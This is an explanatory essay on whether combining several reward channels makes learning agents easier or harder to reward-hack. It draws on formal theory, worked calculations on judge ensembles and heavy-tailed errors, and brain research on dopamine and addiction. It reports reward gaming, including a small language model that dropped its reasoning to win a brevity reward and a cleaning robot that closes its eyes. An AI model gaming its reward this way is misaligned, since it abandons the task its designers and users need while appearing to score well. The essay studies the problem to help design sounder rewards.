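# Do several reward signals make an agent harder or easier to reward-hack?

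## Reward hacking, reward channels and the two opposed answers

Reward hacking occurs when an agent that learns from reward raises its score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. Designers often give an agent several rewards at once, and researchers disagree about whether the extra rewards make reward hacking rarer or more common. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on different rewards and compared their answers to a question about the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. The copy trained with a reward for correctness alone reasoned for 205 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and reached the right answer, 4. Another copy was trained on the sum of that reward and a second one, which rewarded any response under 200 tokens.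 It wrote only eight tokens, with no reasoning, and gave the wrong answer, 1. Each reward was reasonable on its own, since users want correct answers and generally want short ones.

### Proxy reward and true reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to get higher numbers more often. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and a policy's expected return is the total reward it collects on average. The true reward is what the designer needs from the agent or, for an animal, survival and reproduction. Nobody can measure the true reward perfectly, so training uses a proxy reward, a measured signal that stands in for it.

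Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the failure. Let P(π) be the expected proxy return of a policy π, and T(π) its expected true return. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

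Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose that each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy gives the robot a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. The robot then gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. Adding an equal reward for the bedroom removes the hack. The kitchen still earns nothing, but no cleaning plan now earns more than another plan that the owner prefers. Now suppose that the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, and the robot earns 1 for each. This reward covers every room but is still hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 and cleaning the kitchen earns only 1, while the owner values them at 2.5 and 3. So adding a term can remove a hack, but a reward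 with a term for every room can still be hacked if the weights are wrong.

A general result in the same paper limits what adding reward terms can achieve. If the agent can choose any policy, including randomized ones, two reward functions are always hackable unless one of them is constant or both put all policies in the same order. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. When two non-constant linear functions order policies differently, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. A sum of several rewards is itself a reward function, so the result applies to it too. Extra rewards therefore can't rule out hacking in this strict sense, but they can change how easily training finds a hack and how much damage the hack does.

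Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, because it requires only that a bad pair of policies exist, not that training would ever move from one to the other. Li and colleagues adapt it to combined rewards but set a stricter test, counting a case as multi-reward hacking only if every policy that maximizes the combined reward earns less true reward than some alternative. When reward hacking occurs in practice, true reward often rises with the proxy for a while, then falls as the proxy keeps rising. In earlier experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, optimizing hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

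### Reward channels and how they combine

A reward channel is one separately computed signal that feeds an agent's learning, such as a correctness check, a length score or a brain signal for sugar. The answer to the dispute depends on how the channels relate to each other. Redundant channels measure the same thing in different ways, such as two independently trained judges of helpfulness or two cameras that look for dirt on the same floor. If they disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake. Comparing channels does not reveal a shared error, which is a mistake that several channels make on the same input.

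Complementary channels measure different things, such as correctness and brevity. Disagreement between them is normal and doesn't indicate that either is faulty. For example, a long correct answer scores high on correctness and low on brevity. Usually one channel matters most, and this is called the primary channel. The designer adds auxiliary channels to encourage other desirable properties.

Most current systems learn from a single number, so the designer also has to choose a combination rule, the formula that turns several channel values into one. A sum adds the values, often after multiplying each by a weight. A minimum takes the lowest value, so the agent gains only by raising its worst channel. A gate counts one channel only if another is already satisfied. If correctness and brevity are each worth 0 or 1, a short wrong answer scores 1 under an unweighted sum, but 0 under a minimum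 or a gate that counts brevity only when the answer is correct.

### The brain's teaching signals

Some of the most detailed evidence about agents with several reward signals comes from animals, where one substance can act on more than one signal at a time. The best-studied signal involves dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release. In the standard theory these neurons report a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that an animal receives and the reward that it expected:

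δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward the animal has just received, V(now) is the future reward it predicted from its previous situation, and V(next) is the future reward it predicts from the situation it has just entered. The discount factor γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ strengthens the behavior that led to it, and a negative δ weakens that behavior.

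The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* recounts the 1997 study that established the theory. Monkeys saw a flash of light and then received a bit of apple or juice. At first their dopamine neurons fired more strongly when the juice came. After training, the neurons fired at the light instead, and their activity dipped if no juice followed.

The original theory has only one δ, which means that food, water and everything else of value are combined into a single number before any learning takes place. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in eight rats in *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model*. Rats that chose the correct well received a drop of chocolate or vanilla milk. The researchers moved a drop that the rat expected at three seconds forward to half a second. When the flavor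 stayed the same, dopamine firing did not dip at three seconds, which fits the rat treating the early drop as the one it expected. When the flavor also changed, firing did dip at three seconds on the first such trial, as it would if the rat treated the early drop as a bonus and still expected the original. The rats liked the two flavors equally, so a prediction of value alone cannot explain the difference, and the animal must keep several predictions at once. But the same neurons responded about equally to early chocolate and early vanilla, so the experiment shows that several predictions go into the dopamine signal but leaves open whether several distinct signals come out.

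Recordings from different brain regions bear more directly on that point. Dopamine neurons send much of their output to the striatum, a deep structure that helps select actions. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports a different kind of error in the tail, or far end, of the mouse striatum, where dopamine activity tracked how unexpected a movement was, regardless of the outcome's value. This signal made the mice more likely to repeat an established response to a sound, but it could not teach them which response earned a reward. The Transmitter describes other recordings from the same area that showed a response to threats but none to reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in two other parts of the rat striatum tracked prediction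 errors about neutral cues as well as about reward.

Some theorists have responded by replacing the single δ with a list of them. In *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024), each type of reward i has its own prediction, Vᵢ, and its own error, δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now). The animal acts on a weighted sum, V = ΣmᵢVᵢ, in which each weight mᵢ reflects a current need such as hunger or thirst. The model accounts for an experiment in which rats learned to associate a lever with unpleasantly salty water. When researchers first deprived the rats of salt, they approached that lever immediately, before they could have learned that salt was now worth having. The neural evidence is more limited. Millidge and colleagues reanalyzed 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey and found that the responses of seven depended on whether the coming reward was banana or juice. Most of the neurons seemed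 to carry a mixture of the two errors, which counts against each reward having its own set of neurons.

Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, also propose separate value channels, partly so that good outcomes cannot override what an animal has learned about a danger. Their simulations show a difficulty for any such design, which is that accurate channels can still produce a bad choice once a rule combines them. An agent chooses between a left path, which is best for one juice, and a right path, which is best for another. If it learns the ideal value of each path for each juice separately and then adds the values, both paths come to 5. But the left path can yield only 3.5 for the two juices together, and the right path 4.5. The sums are too high because each channel's estimate is correct only if the agent goes on to do whatever suits that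 channel, and the agent cannot do both.

Serotonin is involved in reward learning as well as dopamine. The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning* reports experiments by Robert Malenka's laboratory at Stanford on the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. When a mouse consumed a reward, dopamine release in this region rose and serotonin release fell. Blunting the dopamine neurons while stimulating the serotonin neurons stopped mice from learning a simple association, whereas either intervention alone only weakened the learning. A later study, summarized in Harvard MCB's *Study Reveals Neural Circuit Behind the Brain’s Dopamine–Serotonin “Gas–Brake” System for Reward*, supplied a mechanism: dopamine inhibits certain neurons in the striatum, and serotonin excites the same neurons.

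In reward design terms, serotonin here looks like a brake, a channel that lowers the pull of an action as the agent overdoes it or as it does harm. This description may not hold everywhere. *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value* found that serotonin release in the striatum rises in anticipation of a reward and grows with its value, which a simple brake would not do. Malenka does not believe that the opposition is a general principle.

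Addiction research also studies two other groups of signals. The body's own opioids, such as endorphins, contribute to the pleasure of eating and to pain relief, and morphine and heroin act on the same receptors. Aversive signals mark events to avoid, and they overlap with the dopamine system. According to *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease*, unpleasant events also activate dopamine neurons, and some dopamine pathways to the prefrontal cortex mostly signal that something is bad. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* notes that neurons in the lateral habenula respond to reward outcomes in the opposite direction to dopamine neurons.

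Researchers disagree about to what extent these are separate teaching signals. Nathaniel Daw, Ilana Witten and their colleagues, whose work The Transmitter describes, think much of the variety among dopamine neurons arises because each cell receives only part of the brain's information. Each cell looks specialized, but together they can still produce a full reward prediction error. If so, the apparent channels may be parts of a single channel. Others doubt the prediction-error theory itself. Vijay Namboodiri argues that dopamine marks an event as meaningful enough for the animal to look back for its cause, and Erin Calipari's group found the largest dopamine responses to novelty. Samuel Gershman, who defends the theory, does not find the evidence against it compelling.

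The case for at least partial separation seems fairly good for threats and movements, which have their own signals in a distinct region. It is much weaker for separate food and drink channels in mammals, because the reanalysis by Millidge and colleagues had data from very few neurons.

### Several rewards as checks on each other

Dario Amodei and colleagues gave the optimistic answer in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of research problems in the field. Among ten possible remedies for reward hacking, they suggested that a combination of rewards might be more robust than a single one. The rewards could be different physical implementations of the same function or different proxies for the same informal goal, and the designer could combine them by taking the average, the minimum or a quantile. They described the idea in a few lines and did not test it experimentally.

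The argument that several reward signals make an agent harder to reward-hack is strong. A hack exploits an error in a measurement. With one channel, the agent needs to find only one error, but if there are several and its reward is the lowest of them, it needs a single behavior that every channel overrates at once. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. A second camera on the ceiling would still register the dirt.

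Complementary channels can protect against hacking in a different way, since many hacks exploit whatever the proxy leaves out. Skalse and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimizing a proxy that covers only some of the features that matter can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. Adding a channel for the missing feature corrects the omission, as the payment for the bedroom did in the three-room house.

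Evidence from animals gives this view some indirect support. An essay in Asterisk points out that rewards for survival or reproduction alone would arrive too late to teach an animal anything, and argues that animals evolved many intermediate rewards instead. Fruit flies, for example, have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. This is evidence that having many signals helps animals learn, but not that the signals are hard to exploit.

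*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still supports the optimistic answer, that several reward signals make reward hacking harder. It trains an agent against a set of plausible proxies that are all sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so that the agent cannot specialize in exploiting the flaws of any one. Amodei and colleagues' main reservation about their own earlier proposal was that some bad behaviors may affect all the reward functions in a correlated way. The protection therefore depends on how often the channels share an error.

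### Every reward as another target

The pessimistic answer is that each channel a designer adds gives the agent one more way to raise its combined reward without doing the primary task. Training responds only to the combined reward, regardless of which channel a gain came from. If a correct answer and a short answer each add 1, and short answers are far easier to produce, the agent can raise its reward fastest by writing short answers.

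Li and colleagues defend the most far-reaching version of this view, because in their account no channel needs to be flawed. They argue that the problem comes from combining channels under a rule that treats them all alike when one is easier to satisfy than another. They consider this situation typical. Solving a mathematical problem or passing software tests takes successful reasoning, while almost any model can write a short response or a program that exits immediately.

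If a flawed channel has no upper limit on its value, a large enough error in it outweighs every other channel, so a sum of rewards is only as safe as its most exploitable channel. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests using multiple rewards, but two of its warnings support this argument: reward hacking may become more severe as reward functions become more complicated, and one component of an objective can reinforce itself until it outweighs the rest. Its example is a system that shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular, which makes the type larger again.

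The two answers conflict less than they appear to. Amodei and colleagues had in mind redundant channels combined by an average or a minimum, while Li and colleagues study complementary channels, mostly combined by a sum, so they could both be right about their own case. They still disagree over complementary channels, where adding a reward for a clean bedroom repaired one reward function and adding a reward for brevity ruined another. The difference plausibly lies in how much success on the added channel is worth by itself. A clean bedroom is worth as much to the owner as a clean attic, so rewarding them equally does no harm. A short wrong answer is worth almost nothing to anyone, but in training it received as much reward as a long correct one.

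### Questions for the designer

Someone who has to design a reward with several channels, or to judge one, can work through the matter in this order:

1. How much protection can another channel give, once its errors overlap with those of the channels already in place?
2. Can one action exploit several channels at once, as drugs and rich food do in the brain?
3. Does any channel act as a brake, and does it keep working when the agent pushes hardest?
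4. If the channels are redundant judges, such as an ensemble (several learned judges whose scores a rule combines into one), do they make the same mistakes?
5. Which channel is easiest to earn, and what would an agent do that pursued only that one?
6. Which combination rule removes the reward for that behavior without losing the benefit of the extra channel?
7. What can a test of each channel on its own reveal before training, and which signals should the designer watch during it, including a held-out signal that never trains the agent?

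## Estimate how much protection another channel can give

A designer can answer much of the first question with arithmetic, because the same channels can protect a reward or expose it, depending on the rule that combines them. The probabilities and variances in the worked examples are invented to keep the sums simple. A designer would have to replace them with measured values, but the relationships between the quantities would stay the same.

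### Channels that can each veto

Suppose that an agent earns reward only if every one of several checks passes, as under a minimum or a chain of gates. Call a strategy bad if it does not do the task, and let each check wrongly pass a bad strategy with probability 0.1. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the probability that three of them all pass the same bad strategy is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

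This is a hundredfold improvement on a single check, but training is a search that can turn up rare events. An agent that tries 10,000 bad strategies still finds about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 that earn full reward. Each further independent check divides that number by ten, so the designer needs one more check for every tenfold increase in the number of strategies the agent can try.

Now add a shared error. On 2% of bad strategies every check makes the same mistake, perhaps because all of them take a confident tone for correctness. On the other 98% they err independently, as before. The probability that all three checks pass a bad strategy becomes

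0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098,

and about 210 of the 10,000 survive. The shared error accounts for 200 of these, and more checks with the same weakness cannot remove them.

| Number of checks | Bad strategies that survive, independent errors | Bad strategies that survive, 2% shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,180 |
| 2 | 100 | 298 |
| 3 | 10 | 210 |
| 4 | 1 | 201 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 200 |

The shared error also makes each check slightly worse on its own, but that does not explain the difference, because three checks still let through about 205 if each check's total error rate stays at 10%. Adding a fourth check reduces the survivors only from 210 to 201, while halving the shared error reduces them to about 110. Shared errors also occur in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found cases where every member of an ensemble overrated the same bad answers.

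Checks that can veto an answer also reject some good ones. If each of three checks independently rejects 5% of good answers, only 0.95³ ≈ 86% of good answers pass all three. Counting the bad strategies that pass every check also overstates the danger in some tasks, because such a strategy does harm only if the agent finds it before learning to do the task, or if it earns more reward than doing the task.

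### Channels that each pay

Under a sum, the agent earns something from any channel that it can fool. With the same independent 10% error rates, the probability that a bad strategy fools at least one of three channels is one minus the probability that it fools none:

1 − 0.9³ = 1 − 0.729 = 0.271.

With five channels, the probability that at least one rewards a bad strategy is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.410. Of the 10,000 bad strategies, 1,000 earn something from a single channel, about 2,710 from at least one of three, and about 4,100 from at least one of five. Under a veto, the same three channels left only 10 bad strategies with any reward.

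Shared errors have the opposite effect under this rule. If three channels fail on exactly the same 1,000 bad strategies, those strategies earn reward whether the designer uses a veto or a sum, so copying a channel makes the reward neither harder nor easier to hack. An extra channel that fails on different strategies is useful as a veto, but it gives the agent more strategies to exploit when its reward is added to the total.

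This calculation counts targets but leaves out how much reward each one gives. A strategy that fools one of three equally weighted channels gets a third of the maximum reward, so an agent that can reliably do the task still gets more reward by doing it. The risk is greatest when the task is hard. Li and colleagues prove for a simple model that training then moves toward the easier channel under any symmetric rule that rewards success on one channel alone.

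An error rate of 10% is also far too optimistic for complementary channels, because a strategy that does not do the task can earn a brevity reward almost every time, even if the brevity check makes no mistakes.

### Channels averaged into one score

Judges often give scores rather than verdicts, and a designer may average them. Suppose that K judges score an answer whose true value is V. Judge i reports V + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ has mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average score is V plus the average error. To find the variance of the average error, add K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by K²:

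s² = [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²]/K² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so as K grows, s² falls toward ρσ² but not below it, just as adding checks could not bring the number of survivors below 200.

The effect on optimization is easiest to see in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N candidate answers and the designer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, and true values have mean 0 and variance 1. The average score then has variance 1 + s², and the chosen answer's expected score is E[max of N] × √(1 + s²), where E[max of N] is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

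Part of that score is luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for the part that is real, which is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores, or 1/(1 + s²). Multiplying the two gives the winner's expected true value:

E[max of N] × √(1 + s²) × 1/(1 + s²) = E[max of N]/√(1 + s²).

For σ² = 1, a single judge has s² = 1. Four independent judges have s² = 0 + 1/4 = 0.25, and four judges with ρ = 0.5 have s² = 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. With N = 100, E[max of N] is about 2.51, which gives these results:

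| Judges | Correlation of errors | s² | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 3.20 | 1.97 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.07 | 2.05 |
| Perfect judge | none | 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |

A perfect judge would obtain 2.51, and a single judge's errors reduce that by 0.74. Four independent judges recover about 64% of this loss, but four judges with a correlation of 0.5 recover only 26%, and an unlimited number of them would recover 37%.

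A panel of K judges is worth σ²/s² = K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges. The four correlated judges are worth 1.6, and no panel with that correlation can be worth more than 1/ρ = 2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine language models from seven families and found them worth about two.

This model understates the harm that noisy judges can do. For any s², the winner's true value rises with N, so errors make selection less effective but never make more selection harmful. Reward hacking therefore cannot occur in the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* makes the same point about its own formula. In its experiments, the true reward eventually fell as the proxy rose, so either the errors violated the formula's assumptions or some other process caused the fall.

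### Errors with heavy tails

Whether strong optimization does harm depends largely on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger (the tail of the error distribution). Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. A judge can therefore be accurate on average and still fail on the selected answers.

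Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compare two kinds of error. An error X is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

Normal errors are light-tailed, while financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed example. Kwa and colleagues take a proxy V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and calculate the average V among outcomes whose proxy exceeds a threshold. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without bound as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, the average V returns to what it was before any optimization. (Both results need conditions slightly stronger than light or heavy tails alone.) An extremely high score can come from an excellent answer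 or an enormous error, and when errors are heavy-tailed, the error is a much more likely explanation.

In an invented example, the winner's expected true value first rises and then falls as the number of candidates, N, grows. Suppose a judge scores candidates exactly, except that on one in 1,000 it adds a random error far larger than any difference in true value. If any of the N candidates receives such an error, the one with the largest error wins, and its true value is 0 on average. The winner's expected true value is therefore E[max of N] × 0.999^N. This is 1.52 for N = 10 and 2.27 for N = 100, but it falls to 1.19 for N = 1,000 and almost to 0 for N = 10,000.

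Averaging four such judges makes the result worse because, as with a sum, one judge's extreme error can still decide the winner, even after division by four, and there are now four judges who can make one. At N = 100 the expected true value drops from 2.27 to 1.68. Taking the minimum works far better because each judge can still veto a bad candidate. Such a candidate wins only if all four judges overrate it, which has probability 0.001⁴ if they err independently. Neither method protects against an error that all four judges share.

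Averaging does help when the heavy tails are less extreme. If an error above x has probability 1/x³, averaging four independent judges makes errors above any given large size about 16 times rarer. But the tail keeps its shape, so true value still falls, but later. In Gui and colleagues' simulations of best-of-N selection, making the proxy correlate more closely with the true reward also made the fall under heavy-tailed errors later and smaller, but did not eliminate it.

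Their analysis also covers true rewards with an upper limit, such as correctness. As N grows, the winner's true reward approaches that limit if the errors are normal. It levels off below the limit if they follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, and falls back to that of a random choice if they are heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that a measure and its goal can become negatively correlated when the gap between them follows a power law.

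The optimization method also matters. Developers often penalize a model during training for moving too far from its original behavior. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't guarantee protection against reward hacking when reward errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy can reach a huge average proxy reward by producing outputs with extreme errors so rarely that its behavior hardly changes. Best-of-N selection seems less vulnerable. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that it avoids the severe form of this failure for a class of heavy-tailed rewards whose tails are lighter than any power law.

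Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophic case, which is a reason to limit each channel's value before adding it to others. But limits can also distort a reward. If a trading agent's reward stops falling once losses reach a certain size, the agent has no incentive to avoid larger losses.

### Errors that depend on the answer's quality

Light-tailed errors are not enough protection if judges make larger errors on some answers than on others. Gui and colleagues show that normally distributed errors can make best-of-N do worse than random choice when the variance is greatest on bad answers, because the most extreme scores then come from the answers judged least reliably. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this risk, since the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83 in one of their simulations where the true value eventually fell.

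Kwa and colleagues give an example that also shows what extra judges can do. The true values of the answers have variance 1. A judge makes normally distributed errors with variance 4 on answers whose true value is between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. Its errors average zero at every true value, but selecting strongly for high scores still favors mediocre answers with lucky scores over excellent ones, because the errors are more spread out than the true values.

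Averaging the scores of K independent judges reduces the error variance to 4/K. With five or more judges, the variance falls below 1, and the excellent answers win again under strong enough selection. So redundant channels can sometimes remove a hack, rather than just make it rarer. But if the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.25 or more, the variance never falls below 4 × 0.25 = 1, and no number of judges can remove the hack.

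The evidence on real reward models (models trained to score answers, usually from human preferences) suggests that dependence between errors and true value is the more pressing problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They suspect that this dependence caused the hacking seen in earlier experiments. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, using 32 answers per prompt. In six combinations, all in code generation, the answers with the top eighth of scores were worse than randomly chosen ones. With one of these models, correctness peaked at N = 2 answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. These results don't cover searches larger than 32 answers, and reinforcement learning usually searches much harder than that.

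### What the reward leaves out

So far the danger has come from measurement errors. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) instead assume that every channel is accurate and study what happens to the things no channel measures. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot's reward depends on only J of these attributes, where J < L.

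Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and earn more, so the optimization would not yet have settled.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero. The best outcome gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. Rewarding revenue alone pushes revenue to 10 and the rest to zero, for a total of 10. Rewarding two attributes equally gives a total of 14.1, and rewarding three gives 17.3. Each complementary channel therefore raises the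 total, but a second measure of revenue would not, because the first was already accurate.

The same example shows why early results can mislead. Suppose diversity and well-being start at 7.07 each, revenue and engagement start at zero, and the reward covers only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, total utility rises from 14.1 to 20, then falls back to 14.1. A designer who stopped watching halfway would conclude that the reward worked.

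The loss is limited here only because the attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction ends in a state that is impossible or undesirable. The second condition typically holds when each further gain in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources than the last.

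The theorem supports using complementary channels over redundant ones, but it applies to a fixed reward and unlimited optimization. Utility rises safely if the robot can leave the omitted attributes unchanged. It also rises if the designer regularly updates the reward to cover whatever matters most at that point, provided the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough. Both remedies are hard to apply because a designer who forgot an attribute will not know to protect it. The theorem also assumes accurate channels, so it does not show that adding a badly measured attribute will help.

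In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) reach a similar conclusion for an agent that divides limited effort among several kinds of quality. The agent puts less effort than is ideal into qualities that nobody evaluates. It can also neglect a quality that has its own channel if the reward gives that quality too little weight.

They argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 things to evaluate (10 tools and 45 pairs), and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of these with 10 tools and 10% with 100. The estimate depends on every interaction needing its own check. A test of the final result can catch many faulty interactions at once, so the percentages probably exaggerate the decline in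 coverage, although the direction seems plausible.

### Why no set of channels gives a guarantee

Adding every omitted attribute would still not make a reward safe as Skalse and colleagues define it. Their example of a three-room house shows how strict their definition is. A reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom, with nothing for the kitchen, was unhackable when the owner valued all three rooms equally and the robot followed fixed plans.

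The proxy reward that looked safe is hackable if the robot can act at random. Under one policy, the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, for an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 1.5. Under another, it never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, so both expected rewards are 0.6. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

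Under their theorem, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. This holds for any set of randomized policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every small adjustment to its probabilities. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that nearly maximize the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain such adjustments. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem as a special case of a broader one.

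The theorem also covers combination rules other than a sum. A minimum or a gate that turns the channel values for each action into one number is still a reward function.

The exception is a finite list of policies, such as the fixed cleaning plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy can then be unhackable without matching the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from their statement. The policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on a single line. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent hacking in practice by restricting the available policies or limiting how hard the agent optimizes.

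An extra channel can still greatly reduce the harm a hack does, which the theorem does not measure. If only cleaning the attic earns reward, a robot can earn the maximum and leave the bedroom and kitchen dirty, which loses two-thirds of what the owner wanted. If cleaning the bedroom also earns reward, a robot that earns the maximum can neglect only the kitchen, so the owner loses at most one-third.

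## Check whether one action can exploit several channels at once: drugs and rich food

An agent may need a long search to find a strategy that several channels overrate by chance. But some actions raise several channels every time, because they can supply everything those channels respond to. Drugs and rich food are the best-studied examples. A drug can alter the signals inside the brain, while rich food works through accurate sensors.

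### A drug that acts on one channel

A fully predicted natural reward leaves the prediction error δ at zero, so learning stops. Cocaine, however, raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the animal expected the drug. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, modeled what would happen if this extra dopamine acted as a prediction error. The model replaces the usual formula for δ with

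δ = max{γᵈ[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D}.

Here R is the ordinary reward from the drug, D is the dopamine surge the drug produces chemically, and d is the delay before the reward arrives. Because δ is the larger of the two quantities in the braces, it cannot fall below D. After each trial, V(now) rises by ηδ, where the learning rate η is between 0 and 1.

This worked example ignores the delay and assumes that nothing of value follows the reward. Food worth 1 gives δ = 1 − V. A drug with the same ordinary reward gives δ = max{1 − V + D, D}. V starts at 0, and η = 0.5. Redish's simulations used D = 0.025, but this example uses 0.2 so that the effect is visible within a few trials.

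| Trial | δ for food | Value of food afterwards | δ for the drug | Value of the drug afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 10.75 |

The value of food approaches 1 and stays there. The value of the drug passes 1 on the third trial, and each later dose adds another 0.1. With D = 0.025, each dose would eventually add only 0.0125, so it would take 80 doses to add as much value as the ordinary reward. Redish suggests that this is why people take a drug for its reward at first and only later take it compulsively.

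The runaway growth depends on the lower limit on δ. If the drug's dopamine were simply added to the reward, δ would be 1 − V + 0.2, and learning would stop at V = 1.2. The drug would then be only a slightly better reward than food. Capping the size of each reward would not prevent the growth, because R never exceeds 1 in the example. The drug changes the error after the prediction is subtracted, so no prediction can cancel it.

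Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in the brain grow without bound, and also simulated a version in which dopamine loses 1% of its effect with each dose, leaving about 37% after 100 doses. Values then stay finite, and the simulated behavior is otherwise similar. Simulated agents still chose an alternative reward over the drug if the alternative was large enough. They also took less of the drug as its cost rose, though the decline was only about half as steep as for natural rewards.

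### The test that went against the model

The model makes the unusual prediction that cocaine should not show blocking. In blocking, a rat first learns that a tone predicts food, and then hears the tone while a light is on before each meal. It learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and δ is zero. But with a drug, δ never falls below D, so in the worked example the light would gain 0.1 with every pairing, however well the tone predicted the drug.

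*Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler, 2007) tested this prediction with rats that gave themselves cocaine and found that, contrary to the model, blocking did occur. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes a second test, in which Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. If every dose adds value, the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the results did not fit that prediction.

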